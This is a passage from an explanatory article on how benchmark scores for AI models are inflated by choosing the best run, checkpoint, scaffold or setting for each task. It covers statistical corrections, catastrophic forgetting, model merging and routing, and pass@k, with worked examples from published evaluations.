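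Scores on a single long task can vary greatly between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports that a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 in another. An Opus model's best run also scored 0.80, so a table of best runs would show the two models as equal.

Scores on short tests also vary by chance. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each on three mathematics tests, changing only the random seed used to generate answers. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points, and varied most on the tests of 30 and 40 problems, where one extra correct answer adds 3.3 or 2.5 points. They call these figures standard deviations, but the upper one is probably closer to a range. If a model's successes on different problems are independent, the standard deviation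 on a 30-problem test can't be much more than 9 points. Even with a standard deviation of 5 points, picking the best of five runs would raise the score by almost 6 points on average. Doing this on one test would raise the average of a ten-task composite by about 0.6 points.

Training adds another source of variation. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seed. The table gives the standard deviation between the ten models on five of their benchmarks, averaged over training, and how much picking the best of five would add according to the normal formula.

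| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation (points) | Best of five adds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.2 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 | 0.9 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 1.3 |
| COPA | 100 | 2.15 | 2.5 |

On these five benchmarks, the standard deviation between models is roughly half the standard error from sampling a limited number of questions. All ten models answered the same questions, so their errors were correlated at roughly 0.7 to 0.85. When comparing models this similar, the sampling error is therefore about half of what a tester would calculate by treating the scores as independent.

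This doesn't hold on BIG-Bench Hard, MATH or MMLU, where the standard deviation between models was about 1.6 times the standard error. Random variation in the choice of questions can't explain a spread that large, so the models must have behaved differently, though not necessarily because some were more able. On MMLU, for instance, they still scored close to random guessing.

Variation between seeds is noise to a researcher comparing training methods, but for someone choosing among ten finished models, part of it is a real difference that will persist on new questions. The last column of the table is therefore an upper estimate of the part due to luck. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and found that the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the sampling variation usually reported as error bars.

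Few developers can afford to train a large model ten times to measure how much its scores vary between runs, but most save checkpoints. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether the scatter in scores among the last checkpoints of one run could be used to estimate the scatter between runs. They trained 20 models of 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting weights and ten with the training data in a different order. Across benchmarks, the scatter among final checkpoints closely tracked both kinds of variation, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86 (1 would be a perfect linear match). A developer can therefore roughly estimate training noise from a single run.

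Over the last 30 checkpoints of training, the 1-billion-parameter models' accuracy on ARC Challenge varied by only 1.7 points. If the scores were spread evenly around their average, picking the best of the 30 checkpoints would have added about 0.9 points over a typical one. That is close to the 0.97 points that Chang and colleagues found on their full tests, although the models and tests were very different.

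### Choosing on one half and scoring on the other

A tester who still has the answers to every question can remove the sampling term without new tests by applying the split-half design to every task in the grid. The tester splits each task's questions into halves, finds the configuration that scores best on the first half, and records that configuration's score on the second. Averaging these second-half scores over all tasks gives a corrected composite. Swapping the halves and repeating over many random splits makes the result steadier.

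The correction works because the questions used to choose a configuration aren't used to score it. It needs every configuration's result on every question, so a reader who has only a published table of averages can't apply it. Closely related questions, such as two rewordings of one problem, also have to stay in the same half, or luck on one half would carry over to the other. When variation between attempts is the main problem, as it often is with agents, the tester can split the runs instead, using some to choose the configuration and the others to score it. This doesn't remove luck in the choice of questions.

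A corrected composite still contains the specialisation and version terms, because it can use a different configuration for each task. The tester can estimate both terms from the same split by using the first halves to pick one configuration for all tasks, then scoring it on the second halves. The corrected composite minus this score estimates the specialisation term, and this score minus the reference configuration's score estimates the version term. Both estimates are rough, and either can be negative by chance.

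The method makes each choice using only half the questions, so it picks the wrong configuration more often than it would using all of them. As a result, the corrected composite tends to be slightly too low. This problem can be reduced by choosing on nine-tenths of the questions and scoring on the remaining tenth, then rotating through all ten parts.

### Rerunning the chosen configurations

The simplest correction is to test again. The tester records which configuration won each task, runs only those winners on questions nobody used to choose them, and reports the new scores whatever they are. Keeping the higher of the old and new scores would bring the bias back.

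This takes only one extra run per task, however many configurations were in the original grid. The hard part is finding fresh questions of the same kind. If the new questions are harder or easier, the new average can't be compared with the old one, so the tester should also run the reference configuration on them. The difference between the two scores on the new questions doesn't include selection luck, but it still includes any real specialisation and any real advantage over the released version.

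Rerunning the winners on the old questions takes less work than testing them on new ones, but it doesn't remove the luck of which questions are on the test. Chang and colleagues' study used greedy decoding, so a rerun would have corrected almost nothing.

When all the candidates are repeats of one configuration, the tester doesn't need a new run, because the best guess for the next run's score is the mean of the runs so far. For Qwen 3.6+ on the seven research tasks, that guess is an aggregate of 0.188, provided that the run doesn't fail.

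### Estimating the bias by bootstrap

The bootstrap is a way to estimate how much a result would vary with different data by drawing new samples from the data at hand. To estimate the bias in a composite peak score, a tester can do the following for each task:

1. Draw a new set of questions at random from the old ones, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Use the same draw for every configuration.
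2. Find the configuration with the highest score on the new set.
3. Subtract that configuration's score on the original set from its score on the new one.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and average the differences.

The average over all tasks estimates the bias, and the tester subtracts it from the composite. Using the same draw for every configuration matters because it preserves the correlation between their errors. Like the split-half method, the bootstrap needs question-by-question results but no new runs, and it does not remove the specialisation and version terms. Its advantage over the split-half method is that it uses all the questions to make the choice.

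The bootstrap tends to correct too little because it treats the original scores as the truth. Luck in those scores makes the configurations look more different than they are, and the bias is smaller when configurations really do differ. With equally good configurations and independent, normally distributed errors, the steps above recover only about 70% of the bias on average. A more obvious version, which subtracts the highest original score from the highest new score, recovers about 40%. A bootstrap estimate is a useful warning that a composite is inflated, but splitting the questions or finding new ones is preferable when possible.

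### Reporting the expected best of several tries

A researcher may want to report the best of several tries, for example because users of a method will also try several settings and keep the best. The problem is that different people make different numbers of tries. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed reporting the expected best score after n tries, as a curve over n.

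Suppose that a researcher has N results, sorted from lowest to highest as v_1 to v_N. If somebody drew n results from this list at random, with replacement, the chance that all of them would be no higher than v_i is (i/N)^n. The chance that v_i itself would be the highest is this number minus the same expression for the result below it. The expected best is therefore

sum over i of v_i × [(i/N)^n − ((i − 1)/N)^n]

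If five runs score 50, 52, 54, 56 and 58, the formula with n = 1 gives their mean, 54. With n = 2, the weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, and the expected best score is 55.6.

This estimate is a little too low because drawing with replacement can pick the same run twice. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that it is biased and derived an unbiased alternative. In the example, the alternative averages the higher score over all ten pairs of different runs, which gives 56.0. The gap between the two estimates grows with n, and at n = 5 the original formula gives 57.2 although the best of the five runs is 58. Tang, Lee and colleagues also found that bootstrapped confidence intervals around the original estimate were poor.

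Dodge and colleagues showed why the number of tries matters by testing two programs that judge the sentiment of a sentence, with 50 random settings for each. A simple statistical method had the higher expected score with fewer than 10 tries, but a neural network did with more. The same problem arises when one developer reports the best of two checkpoints and another reports the best of ten. Comparing both at n = 2 would solve it if the conditions for the method held.

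The formula assumes that each result is an independent draw from the same source, as with repeated runs or randomly chosen settings. Checkpoints from one training run usually don't meet this assumption, because they improve over time and neighbouring ones resemble each other. The formula also doesn't suit settings that somebody adjusted by hand after seeing earlier results.

An expected-best score still includes the sampling term, but makes it visible by stating the number of tries, n. The value at n = 1 is the expected score from a single try. If the tries include different configurations, the result also includes specialisation and version differences.

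### Averaging before choosing

A tester can also average several runs to reduce chance variation before choosing a score. The average of ten independent runs varies about a third as much as a single run, and the gain from picking the best average shrinks in proportion. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for small mathematics tests, and Bjarnason and colleagues advise testers to base the number of runs on the size of the difference they hope to detect. Averaging does not remove chance differences due to the choice of questions, so a composite of averaged scores still has some sampling bias.

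Heineman and colleagues suggest averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints instead of relying on one. They tested this by using the scores of pairs of small models, trained on different data, to predict which data would be better for a larger model. With a smoother measure than accuracy, averaging over checkpoints for both the small and large models raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average of 30 tasks. Unlike a maximum, an average over checkpoints isn't biased upward by luck. But it describes several checkpoints, so it can be too high or too low for the one the developer releases.

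## Checkpoints with different strengths

The specialisation term comes from real differences between checkpoints, so better testing can't remove it. Its size depends mostly on how the developer trained the model.

### Why tasks peak at different times

Tasks need different amounts of training, so the last checkpoint may not be best at every task. If it were, the specialisation term would be zero. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced Google's T5 language model, used 262,144 fine-tuning steps for every task and describes this number as a trade-off. Tasks with a lot of data benefit from more training, but on tasks with little data the model soon overfits, meaning that it memorises its training examples and gets worse on new ones. When one run covers both kinds of task, an early checkpoint may be best for the small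 tasks and a late one for the large tasks.

The T5 experiments showed how much the mixture of training data matters. When the model trained on every task equally often, it averaged 76.1 on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks. When it trained on tasks in proportion to their size, with a cap on the largest, it averaged up to 81.7. The paper suggests that the model with the lower score may have overfitted the small tasks, or trained too little on the large ones or on general text.

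Training on one task can also damage performance on another, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Keung and colleagues saw signs of it when they fine-tuned a multilingual model on English examples only. They compared pairs of checkpoints whose accuracy in another language differed by at least half a point, and counted how often English accuracy had changed in the same direction. On XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the two moved together 88% of the time for French but only 35% for Turkish, so Turkish accuracy usually fell when English accuracy rose. The Turkish questions were translations of the English ones, so a difference in content can't explain this. Keung and colleagues believe the model was losing some of what it had learned about other languages in its original training.

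Developers can protect old abilities, but the protection can make new ones harder to learn. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measured both effects in a small image-recognition network. They divided the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, into ten groups and trained the network on one group after another. With ordinary training, its accuracy on the newest group was 2 points lower than that of a network trained on all the groups together. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which discourages changes to the parameters that matter most for earlier groups, the network forgot almost nothing, but the shortfall on the newest group rose to 7 points.

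### The forgetting measure

Chaudhry and colleagues also proposed a way to measure forgetting, which turns out to be close to the overstatement of a composite peak score. Suppose a network learns k tasks in order, and write a(l, j) for its accuracy on task j after it has trained on the first l tasks. The forgetting of an earlier task j is its best past accuracy minus its current accuracy:

f(j) = [max over l < k of a(l, j)] − a(k, j)

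The forgetting measure F is the average of f(j) over the k − 1 earlier tasks. In their example, a network's accuracy on its first task is 0.7 after it learns that task, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after the next three. Forgetting on the first task is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. An older measure started from the accuracy right after the network learned the task, so it would give 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 and leave out the temporary gain from learning the second task.

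A composite peak score built from the same checkpoints would also use the 0.8, and its overstatement relative to the final checkpoint on this task would also be 0.3. The two quantities differ in which checkpoints and tasks they count:

- **The final checkpoint.** The forgetting measure leaves it out of the maximum. If accuracy on an earlier task is highest at the end of training, f(j) is negative. The composite would simply use the final checkpoint for that task, so its overstatement there is zero.
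- **The newest task.** The forgetting measure leaves it out of the average. The composite includes it, but the final checkpoint is normally the best at the task it has just learned, so the overstatement there is usually zero too.

If no f(j) is negative and the final checkpoint is best on the newest task, then

overstatement relative to the final checkpoint = F × (k − 1) / k

If some f(j) are negative, the overstatement is larger than this, because gains on some tasks no longer cancel losses on others. A developer who also saved checkpoints partway through each task could get an even higher composite score.

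The table applies the formula to the CIFAR-100 results, where k is 10. PI and RWalk are two other methods of protecting earlier abilities. Chaudhry and colleagues developed RWalk, and the last column is calculated from their published figures.

| Training method | Final checkpoint's average accuracy (%) | Forgetting (F) | Composite peak score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 44.4 | 0.36 | 76.8 |
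| EWC | 72.8 | 0.001 | 72.9 |
| PI | 73.2 | 0 | 73.2 |
| RWalk | 74.2 | 0.004 | 74.6 |

Without protection, the composite overstates the final checkpoint by 32 points, far more than luck could produce. Specialisation probably explains most of this gap, because the earlier checkpoints had not yet learned the later groups and so could not have been good at all ten. If the final checkpoint had instead become worse at everything, an earlier checkpoint would have had the higher average, and the loss would have counted towards the version term.

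The unprotected network would rank first among the four methods by composite score, although its final checkpoint was by far the worst. This is because a composite score fully counts an ability even if the model has since lost it.

These results come from an extreme case. The network was small, and it never saw a group of classes again after moving on to the next. Developers of language models often mix many kinds of data throughout training, so their checkpoints probably differ much less.

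Chaudhry and colleagues found even more forgetting, 0.62, when an unprotected network learned handwritten digits two at a time and the test didn't say which pair an image came from. That figure doesn't directly measure how much a composite score would overstate the network's ability, because the test became harder as training went on. The network had to choose between two digits after the first task and among ten after the last, so the earlier scores would have looked better even if it had forgotten nothing. The same problem affects any composite that combines an early checkpoint's score on an easy version of a test with a late checkpoint's score on a harder one.

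### Separate checkpoints in earlier research

For years, researchers have chosen a separate checkpoint for each task, often openly and for a stated reason. In 2019, the T5 researchers saved a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, and for models fine-tuned on several tasks, they chose the best checkpoint for each task independently. They wanted to compare multi-task training with the usual approach of fine-tuning a separate copy of the model for each task. Because the usual approach already produces a different model for each task, they let the multi-task run use different checkpoints to make the comparison fairer.

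Even with the best checkpoint chosen separately for each task, multi-task training did worse than the usual approach on most benchmarks. It scored 81.4 on GLUE, compared with 83.3, and 67.3 on SuperGLUE, compared with 71.4. A single checkpoint from the multi-task run could not have scored higher, so the conclusion still holds. Choosing checkpoints this way would matter to a reader who took 81.4 as the score of a single model on all the GLUE tasks.

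Luck also affected the T5 scores. Except in the final experiments, the researchers chose checkpoints and reported scores on the same validation examples. CB, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, had only 56 validation examples, and the baseline's score on it had a standard deviation of 3.2 points across ten training runs. A fine-tuning run produced about 52 checkpoints, and picking the best one probably raised the reported score noticeably on a task this small.

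Researchers working on multilingual models arrived at the same practice because their results did not reproduce. Keung and colleagues compared four papers that had fine-tuned the same model on the same English documents and tested it in other languages. The reported English accuracies were within 1 point of each other, but the Japanese accuracies ranged from 56.5% to 73.2%. In their own experiments, Keung and colleagues found that the standard practice of choosing the checkpoint with the best English score was a significant cause of such variation.

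For the oracle scores they recommended, they instead chose each language's checkpoint using validation examples in that language. On XNLI, this raised the best accuracy across ten training runs by 2.0 points in Thai, 0.3 in Bulgarian and Urdu, and 0.1 in Vietnamese, and made no difference in French. These gains may understate the benefit within one run, because the baseline scores, from checkpoints chosen using English examples, could already come from different runs for different languages.

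The 3.9-point gain that Schmidt, Vulić and Glavaš found for named entities is larger and includes no selection luck. But it still combines the specialisation and version terms, because one earlier checkpoint might have beaten the last one in most languages.

Another approach used a single checkpoint for all the languages. Keung and colleagues point out that the developers of XLM-R, a larger multilingual model, selected checkpoints using the validation examples from all the languages jointly. This still requires examples in every language, but the averaged scores all come from one model.

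*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compares ways of training one network on several tasks. In two of its experiments, each score describes one checkpoint. For CelebA, where the network had to recognise 40 attributes of a face, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest average validation accuracy. Most training methods reached that peak before the last epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data), so the last checkpoint was often not the best one. For Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks, they averaged the success rate over all the tasks before taking the highest value reached in training.

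Choosing a checkpoint was harder on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network had to label objects and estimate how far away they were. Labelling accuracy and distance error have different units, so Kurin and colleagues could not simply average them. They allowed a different checkpoint for each measure, and noted that this maximises performance on each task but is slower to use, since a user may have to run several models. They chose the checkpoints on validation images and reported results on test images, so lucky selection did not inflate the reported scores.

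Kurin and colleagues add that any selection scheme served their purpose of comparing training methods fairly, as long as it was applied consistently. This is reasonable when the methods train on all tasks together. It would be a weak argument in the CIFAR-100 example, where consistently choosing the best checkpoint for each task would reverse the ranking in favour of the network that forgot the most.

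### One checkpoint for all tasks

Comparing tasks on a common scale makes it easier to choose one checkpoint for all of them. In *AutoMixAlign*, Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to be helpful, harmless and good at coding, using pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. The typical size of a model's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, can differ between tasks, so they compared tasks by accuracy instead. Accuracy here is the fraction of pairs in which the model gives the better answer a higher probability than the worse one, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

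They saved a checkpoint every half epoch for three epochs and chose one as follows:

1. Measure each checkpoint's accuracy over all the tasks on a set of evaluation pairs.
2. Put an interval of one standard error on either side of each accuracy.
3. Find the checkpoint with the highest accuracy.
4. Keep the earliest checkpoint whose interval overlaps with that one's.

The last step avoids choosing a later checkpoint for a small advantage that might be luck. Corrado and colleagues then ran all the benchmarks on the chosen checkpoint, so each average they report is a single-configuration score. They chose the checkpoint using answer pairs rather than benchmark results, so the choice did not inflate the benchmark scores as picking the highest ones would have.

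Their training method also tries to stop tasks from peaking at different times. It first trains a specialist model on each task's data, then trains one general model on all the data. Once the general model's loss on a training example is as low as the specialist's, that example no longer affects training. When Corrado and colleagues removed this limit from one version of the method, the model's loss fell below the coding specialist's before they saved the first checkpoint. The model scored 48.6% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, compared with 55.8% with the limit and 49.9% before any of this training. Choosing a different checkpoint for the composite score would not have solved the problem, because the model had already passed the specialist's loss in every saved checkpoint.

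### When users can get the composite score

A developer can sometimes make a composite score describe something people can use, most simply by releasing several variants, such as a coding model and a general model, and letting users choose. This works when users know which kind of task they have and are willing to switch models. But if the best score on some benchmark comes from an early checkpoint that the developer never releases, the composite includes performance that no user can get.

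A developer can avoid choosing between the variants by merging them, which means averaging their parameters to produce one new model. The merged model takes no more computing power to run than any of the originals. The table below uses results from Corrado and colleagues to show how much of a composite score merging can recover. It compares their best specialist, the specialists' composite peak score, an equal-weight merge of the specialists, and one general model trained with the version of their method that gives lagging tasks more weight. The composites and the shares recovered are calculated from their benchmark scores.

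| Abilities trained | Best specialist | Specialists' composite | Merged model | Share of gap recovered by merging | General model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, coding | 38.8 | 42.2 | 39.4 | 18% | 41.8 |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | 45.2 | 53.4 | 50.5 | 65% | 53.5 |
| All three | 47.0 | 53.8 | 51.5 | 66% | 54.4 |

Merging recovered between about a fifth and two-thirds of the gap between the best specialist and the composite, depending on the weights. For helpfulness and coding, giving the helpfulness specialist three-quarters of the weight raised the merged model's average to 40.4, which recovered 47% of the gap. Giving it only a quarter lowered the average to 37.7, below that of either specialist. A developer who tries many weightings and reports the one with the best benchmark scores again benefits from selection luck.

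The general model beat the specialists' composite in two of the three cases. A composite is the highest score possible from choosing among the existing models for each benchmark, but further training can produce a single model that does better. These comparisons are rough because Corrado and colleagues evaluated only one model for each method and set of abilities, but the largest differences between the specialists are clearly real. On Toxigen, which measures how often a model avoids toxic answers, the harmlessness specialist scored 100% and the helpfulness specialist scored 36.1%.

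Routing keeps the variants separate and uses a program to choose which one answers each request. It can match the composite score only if the program can identify the right variant from the request alone. This is usually easy when the tasks are in different languages, because the language is visible in the request. It is harder when two benchmarks contain similar questions but favour different checkpoints.

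The helpfulness and harmlessness specialists show how accurate a router has to be. Sending every request to the better specialist for its benchmark would give an average of 53.4, and sending every request to the worse one would give 23.9. If the router chooses correctly with the same probability p on every request, the expected average is roughly

23.9 + 29.4 × p

The router must be right more than 72% of the time to beat the better specialist used alone, and more than 90% of the time to beat the merged model. These thresholds are high because each specialist is so weak at the other's task. The developer also still has to keep two models running.

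A benchmark can hide this difficulty by identifying the task for the model. On the handwritten digits, Chaudhry and colleagues found that a network protected with PI averaged 99.3% when the test revealed which pair of digits an image came from, but 57.6% when it had to choose among all ten digits. They point out that if each task contained only one digit, revealing the task would give away the answer. A composite over very small categories has a similar weakness, because knowing which category a question belongs to may be a large part of solving it.

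No router can recover the sampling term. If five runs of the same configuration get different scores, nothing about a new request shows which run would have done best on it. For the same reason, a router usually can't match a solved-at-least-once score, because it would have to predict which attempt will succeed on each problem. A program that checks finished answers, such as a set of software tests, can sometimes pick out the successful attempt, but the user has to pay for all the attempts.

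A router and its variants together form a separate configuration. The developer can run the whole system on every task and report its average, which will include the router's mistakes. If customers use that system, this average measures the performance they get, while the composite only estimates what a perfect router could achieve.

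## Different prompts, tools, effort levels and numbers of attempts

A single checkpoint can get many different scores depending on the prompt, tools, effort level and number of attempts. Picking the best settings for each task produces a composite peak score, just as picking the best checkpoint for each task does. Scores can also differ much more between settings than between neighbouring checkpoints.

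### Prompts, scaffolds and other settings

Prompt wording often matters little on simple tests of recent models. Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss with several prompts and temperatures on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences weren't statistically significant on so few questions. Scores varied by a similar amount when the settings stayed the same, so a tester who reported only the highest score would mostly be selecting for luck.

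Scaffolds matter far more on agentic tests, in which the model uses tools over many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The scaffold has this much influence because it supplies the tools and the instructions for using them.

Scores can also depend on the interface used to reach the model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer programming interface, and the developer MiniMax reports a 23-point gain on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, from using its own interface instead of a common standard. The connection can also change settings without the tester's knowledge. When Epoch AI reached gpt-oss through an intermediary, one provider did not receive the correct effort setting, so the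 model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. A tester who recorded only the requested settings would have reported results for three effort levels when the model had run at only one.

More computation usually raises scores, whether from higher effort, a larger budget or several agents working together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports 55.1% at low effort, 61.1% at medium and 65.4% at maximum on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. On BrowseComp, which tests web research, the model's best score was 83.7% with one agent and 86.6% with several.

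When a model scores higher with a larger budget of tokens (fragments of words), part of the gain can be luck. GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath when Epoch AI allowed it 100,000 tokens per problem, and 29% with ten times as many. It had exceeded the original limit on only 3% of the problems, so the larger budget can't explain the whole gain.

### Two scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on two scaffolds. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the first, Standard, as a minimal interface that is the same for every developer's models. Here the model has to decide which notes to carry forward as it plays. The second,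 Provider Adapter, uses features that the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction).

| Effort level | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
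| low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

One model therefore has twelve scores, from 17.5% to 99.9%. ARC Prize put two of them in its summary, the highest on each scaffold (62.7% and 99.9%), which come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, scores on the two scaffolds differed by 36 to 81 points.

Scores varied by 45 points across effort levels on the Standard scaffold, but by only 3 on the Provider Adapter. A tester therefore can't measure the effects of scaffold and effort separately and add them together. More effort isn't always better either, since Astra did much worse at low effort than with none on the Standard scaffold.

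The Provider Adapter scored higher at every effort level, so the difference is mostly that one configuration is better than the other, which belongs in the version term. Replacing the 62.7% with the 99.9% would raise an average of ten benchmarks by 3.7 points.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, used the 99.9% score. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, press coverage, including TNW's own, widely compared this score with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the 7.8% came from the Standard scaffold. With both models on that scaffold, Astra's lead was 55 points instead of 92, so about two-fifths of the apparent lead came from the change of scaffold.

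### The results table for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's main results table for Claude Opus 4.6 shows what a developer can lose by keeping its settings fixed. The table's 11 rows cover tasks from repairing software to answering exam questions in many languages. Unless otherwise noted, each Opus 4.6 score is an average over five runs at maximum effort with default sampling settings. The scaffold still varies with the benchmark because a software task needs different tools from an exam.

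The system card also gives three higher scores that Anthropic did not use as the main entries.

| Benchmark | Score in the table (%) | Higher score (%) | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using tools) | 59.5 | 62.7 | High effort instead of maximum |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8 | 81.4 | Extra instructions in the prompt |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 68.8 | 69.2 | High effort instead of maximum |

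The extra instructions for SWE-bench Verified told the model to use tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times, and to write its own tests before starting on the problem.

Opus 4.6 missed first place on two benchmarks because of the fixed settings. On MCP-Atlas, it scored 59.5%, below its predecessor, Opus 4.5 (62.3%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (60.6%). Its score outside those settings, 62.7%, would have beaten both. On SWE-bench Verified, it finished 0.1 points behind Opus 4.5 but would have finished ahead with the other prompt. Using all three higher scores would raise the mean of the 11 rows only from 79.3 to 79.7.

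The GPT-5.2 column is less uniform. Its Terminal-Bench score of 64.7% matches a result that Anthropic reproduced for GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding variant, using OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI. Anthropic tested Claude on a different scaffold, Terminus-2, on which GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5%. Opus 4.6 therefore leads by 0.7 points in the table but by 7.9 points when both models use Terminus-2.

Other entries in the column match different variants in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025). The 93.2% on GPQA Diamond and 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2 belong to GPT-5.2 Pro, a slower and more expensive version. The remaining seven scores match GPT-5.2 Thinking, which scored 92.4% and 52.9% on those two benchmarks. None of the three variants a customer could choose has all the scores in the column.

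The ten GPT-5.2 scores average 78.3, or 77.4 if the Thinking variant's scores replace Pro's and the Terminus-2 result is used for Terminal-Bench. Opus 4.6 averages 79.9 on the same ten benchmarks, so these substitutions widen its lead from 1.6 points to 2.6. Anthropic's choices therefore favoured its competitor, which is a cautious way to support a claim that Claude is ahead. But using the same column to track a single OpenAI model's capability would be misleading.

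Even two results on the same named scaffold can differ. TechInformed reports that the public Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists Opus 4.6 on Terminus 2 at 62.9%, plus or minus 2.7 points, compared with Anthropic's 65.4%. The gap is within that margin, so it may be due to chance. Different resource limits could also have contributed, since Anthropic let tasks use up to three times the resources the benchmark specifies before stopping them.

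### Solving a problem at least once

The number of attempts is also a setting, and it has a large effect on the score when one success is enough to count a task as solved. The usual measure is pass@k, the expected share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts with the same configuration.

If the model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

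1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the average of this expression over all problems, so it depends on how success is spread across them as well as on mean accuracy. The table shows three invented benchmarks on which a model has a mean accuracy of 50%.

| Chance of solving each problem | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every problem | 50% | 75% | 97% | 99.9% |
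| 0.9 on half, 0.1 on the other half | 50% | 59% | 70% | 83% |
| 1 on half, 0 on the other half | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With five attempts, the model in the second row solves nearly all the easy problems at least once. Its chance of solving a hard problem at least once is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, so the average is about 70%. More attempts help most when each attempt's outcome is uncertain. For a given mean accuracy, pass@k is highest when every problem has the same chance of success.

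Even with results for every problem, putting each problem's observed success rate into the formula gives an estimate that tends to be too low. If a tester made n attempts at a problem and c of them succeeded, an unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain a success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With two successes in ten attempts and k = 5, this formula gives 78%, whereas the simpler formula with p = 0.2 gives 67%.

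Pass@k means little on tests that a model can pass by guessing. On a question with four possible answers, random guessing succeeds at least once in five attempts 76% of the time. Epoch AI notes that FrontierMath avoids this problem because most of its answers are large integers or complicated expressions.

Averages that combine different values of k are hard to interpret. In its summary of Opus 4.6's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic reports nearly 100% on the Cybench benchmark at pass@30 and 66% on the CyberGym benchmark at pass@1. A model with only a 15% chance of solving each problem in a single attempt would score about 99% at pass@30, so the first result alone can't show whether the model solves such problems reliably. An average of the two results would mix the rate of solving a problem at least once in 30 attempts with the rate of solving it in one.

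### Repeated runs on FrontierMath

A model's success rate can vary widely between problems. In Epoch AI's experiment with GPT-5, one run solved 85 of the 290 FrontierMath problems on average, two runs together solved 101, and 32 runs together solved 134. If all the problems had been equally hard for the model, two runs would have solved about 145, and 32 runs would almost certainly have solved all 290.

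The counts also show how consistent the model was. Two runs that solve 85 problems each and 101 different problems between them must have 69 in common. If GPT-5 solved a problem in one run, it therefore had about an 81% chance of solving it in another, compared with 8% if it had failed.

Each doubling of the number of runs added fewer solved problems. Going from one run to two added 16, and going from 16 to 32 added 4. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5's score would probably level off below 50%, although it could not rule out very slow growth. As a check, it gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no run had solved, and none of the attempts succeeded.

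Adding a different system increased the number of problems solved by more than rerunning the same one. The pool of 127 runs that solved 57% of the problems included 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could search the web. These runs solved 18 problems that all 32 GPT-5 runs had missed. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other system in the pool solved, compared with one for GPT-5. Epoch AI attributes this to web search, because some FrontierMath problems require adapting obscure knowledge. But the two systems may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of web search.

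Most of the pooled runs were less varied. Epoch AI sorted the runs into six groups, mainly by model, and found that 140 of the 165 solved problems were solved in at least two groups. It estimated that the pooled score would stay below 70% even if all the runs were repeated endlessly.

### A fixed budget on open problems

The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark separates a fixed test from a looser search for solutions. It consists of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved when the benchmark was created in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs.

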